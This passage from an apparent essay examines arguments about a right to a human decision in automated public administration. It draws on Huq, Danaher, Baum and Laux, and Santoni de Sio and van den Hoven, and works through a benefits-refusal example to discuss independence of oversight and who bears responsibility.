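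### Hearing one person's case

Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after failing an automated background check that gathered data about her from the web. The check had flagged her by mistake, which came to light only when "one conscientious human being" looked into it. Huq (2020) takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil in *A Right to a Human Decision*. The case seems to support human judgement, and Huq calls it troubling, but he still doubts that people should have a general right to have a human decide.

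The individual justice argument for such a right is that authorities should judge a person on her own circumstances rather than on what usually happens with people like her. Geddes argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms draw their authority from patterns in a population, whereas courts have traditionally drawn theirs from carefully evaluating the individual. Huq cites research by Reuben Binns and colleagues on how people perceive algorithmic decisions, in which some thought it unfair in principle to decide something important from past data.

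Huq replies first that machines will often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do. American courts treat accuracy as a property of a whole process, which has to keep the risk of error acceptably low across many cases. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who took over found far fewer. Taylor's case shows that a person can correct a machine's error, but to compare the two processes, we would also need to know how many applicants a human-run background check would have wrongly rejected.

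Solove and Matsumi (2024) call this kind of reply the "Awful Human Argument" and are sceptical of it when the decisions are about people. They point out that algorithms change the nature of a decision. For example, an official might ask what the warehouse worker's payment was for, while a predictive system estimates whether people with such payments usually earn too much. That estimate could be very accurate without establishing what the payment was for. Huq partly allows for this, since he accepts that current tools are badly suited to questions about causes or values.

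He also argues against the idea that people have an interest in taking part in a decision about them even if it won't change the result. His example is the right to counsel in American criminal trials, where defendants usually have a lawyer speak for them. He concludes that this right mainly protects the choice of a representative, not personal involvement for its own sake. This is a fair reading, although a defendant who talks to her lawyer has at least told her story to someone.

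Huq is also wary of appeals to dignity. A 2011 survey found that US Supreme Court justices had used the word in five different senses, and he thinks it is useful only as part of a fuller theory. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, opens with a passage from Plato that suggests what such a theory might contain. In it, a doctor learns from his patients, teaches them what he can, and prescribes nothing until he has persuaded them to agree. Plato's speakers prefer him to an equally skilled doctor who simply treats people. A caseworker can treat the warehouse worker in this way by phoning her and explaining the income rule, but not by signing a refusal after two minutes, so the dignity argument doesn't support every requirement for a human signature.

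Huq divides the reasons people may want to give into those that show a decision is inaccurate and those that ask for an exception to a rule. The back pay is the first kind, and the office could deal with it by adding a question about overdue wages to the form. A human is harder to replace when nobody foresaw the reason. Suppose a claimant appears to earn too much because her sister is in hospital and has her wages paid into the claimant's account. No question on the form covers this, but an official could understand it at once and check whether the law lets officials disregard the money. This is the best argument for individual human judgement, but it applies only to people with something unusual to explain, so the office doesn't need a person to decide the other claims.

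People already design most machine decisions, so Huq argues that a right to a human decision means something only if a human exercises judgement after the machine has classified the individual. He would usually prefer a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". A score is calibrated, in the usual sense, if about 90 of every 100 claimants given a 90 per cent chance of exceeding the income limit do exceed it. But the other ten qualify for the benefit, and they still need a way to show that the prediction is wrong about them, which calibration alone doesn't provide.

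### Can people understand and take part?

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, asks what gives public authorities the right to impose decisions in the first place. He judges a procedure both by its results and by how it treats people. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
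2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and comprehension.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. Software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so very different products end up side by side, and workers need the software to plan their route. They understand that the arrangement saves space, but nobody could follow it in detail. Danaher fears that public decisions could become just as hard to follow. If software selects people for a tax investigation, he doesn't think it is enough to tell them that the software finds likely tax evaders. He thinks they need to be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though not every line of code.

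Danaher sees three obstacles to building software that people can understand: companies and governments keep their systems secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers may be unable to explain, and each program interacts with many others. These obstacles are serious when a model trained on old claims produces a score, but much less so when a simple program applies a published income rule. Huq adds that we can't see into an official's mind either, so opacity doesn't clearly separate machines from people. A claimant may find it easier to criticise a published rule than a caseworker's hunch.

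Getting rid of algorithms would also have drawbacks. Danaher points out that they can help understaffed tax agencies find evaders and might reduce the influence of officials' unconscious biases, although programmers can build in biases too. *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, a later reply to him, likewise finds good reasons for governments to use algorithms to support decisions.

Danaher's argument only weakly supports keeping a human in the loop, though it is often read as a defence of doing so. He considers human review a possible remedy but doubts that it would be enough by itself, since a reviewer who can't understand the software may be unable to second-guess it. He also wants the people affected by a decision to participate in it, and a caseworker doesn't participate on the claimant's behalf just by being human. Publishing the income rule and letting claimants dispute their figures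 before a refusal would address his concerns better than requiring a second signature.

### Someone outside the process

Baum and Laux want the overseer to be outside the process that normally produces a decision. Someone whose approval the process needs is part of it, so she would have to oversee herself. A caseworker who approves 200 claims a day may sense that she is going too fast, but she also has a target to meet and past approvals to defend. Baum and Laux therefore argue that a well-prepared supervisor of the kind Article 14 of the AI Act calls for may protect people better than the mere human presence that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require.

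Sometimes only one person is available for both roles, which Baum and Laux treat as a design problem. An organisation can add an independent overseer at another level, for example to look for patterns across many decisions. It can also show the first person where her judgements differ from an independent benchmark, which might make her less inclined to follow the software.

However, a person can be outside the process and still think the way the software does. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in an intensive care unit. The system issues alerts without her, so she is outside the chain in their sense. But over time she has learned to recognise danger partly through its predictions, and what she learned shapes her judgement even when she overrules it. They call this hybrid intelligence, as opposed to complementary intelligence, in which the person could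 have reached the same judgement without the system. An auditor who learned from the benefits software what a suspicious claim looks like would have the same problem. To be independent, she would need evidence from elsewhere, such as payslips from a random sample of claims.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, adds that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. He borrows from democratic theory the idea that people can reasonably trust institutions that have distrust built into them. For instance, voters have more reason to trust a government they can remove. Laux likewise wants organisations to design oversight roles on the assumption that overseers may fail. The benefits office could require its auditors to give reasons, replace them every few years and have somebody else recheck a sample of their work.

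These are good reasons to separate whoever checks the work from whoever does it, rather than humans from machines. Companies use outside auditors to check their human accountants too. In the benefits office, the software and the caseworkers would be on one side and the auditor on the other. Someone who studies the office as a single sociotechnical system can readily accept this, and may find it easier to see why a caseworker can't be an independent check.

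### Who answers for the refusal?

The main objection to sociotechnical approaches is that if the whole system acts, no one answers for what it does. This confuses explaining an outcome with assigning responsibility for it. Explaining an outcome means finding out what produced it and what would have prevented it, while assigning responsibility means settling who must justify it, put it right or take the blame. Narayanan (2025), in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, argues that we can assess the harms of algorithmic decisions only in the organisational and political contexts where people use them. That is a good reason to look widely for explanations, but it doesn't follow that responsibility must be spread just as widely.

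Several people contributed to the refusal of the warehouse worker's claim: the employer who didn't label the back pay, the developer who wrote the income rule, the manager who allowed two minutes per claim and the caseworker who agreed with the software. If any one of them had acted differently, the worker might well have got her money, so we can't sensibly say that the developer caused 40 per cent of the refusal and the caseworker 10 per cent. But we don't need percentages to know that the benefits office owes her the money, because it made the decision and the law entitles her to the benefit.

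Responsibility itself takes several forms, and they don't all require a named human.

| What is at stake | Who should answer | Is a named person needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying the missing benefit | The benefits office | No, it owes the money whoever made the mistake |
| Hearing her explanation | An official who can reverse the refusal | Yes, especially if the form didn't foresee her reason |
| Correcting the income rule | Whichever organisation controls the rule | Yes, someone has to know that this is their job |
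| Taking the blame | Anyone who could have understood and prevented the error | Yes, but perhaps nobody qualifies |

Blame is the hardest of these. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some kinds of legal liability require little more than having caused the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. They also explain that responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but she is responsible because she chose to drink before driving. Similarly, if the manager kept the limit at two minutes after learning that caseworkers needed ten, he is a better person to blame than the caseworker who ran out of time.

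The caseworker has a duty too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a system's operators should check whether it lets them do what they ought to do, and that its designers should make this check reasonably easy. If she told her manager that two minutes was too short and he ignored her, she has met that duty, and blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone. If nobody could reasonably have discovered the problem with back pay, there may be no one to blame, but the office still has to pay.

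The objection is stronger against an office that is accountable only as an organisation. A claimant can make such an office pay without first finding a guilty individual. But the office could pay every claimant who complains about back pay and still leave the rule unchanged, because correcting it is nobody's job. Someone must be responsible for correcting the rule and have the authority and time to do it.

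The office might also keep blaming the software company for the income rule, while the company blames the office for not checking. The law could prevent this by making the office responsible to the claimant first, then letting it recover its costs from the company if the software was at fault. The warehouse worker could then get her money without having to work out how the system failed.

She would still need to know whom to call. The name on her refusal letter should belong to someone who can reopen the file, listen to her and change the result. That person doesn't have to be the caseworker who approved the refusal, and if Baum and Laux are right about independence, someone else would be better.
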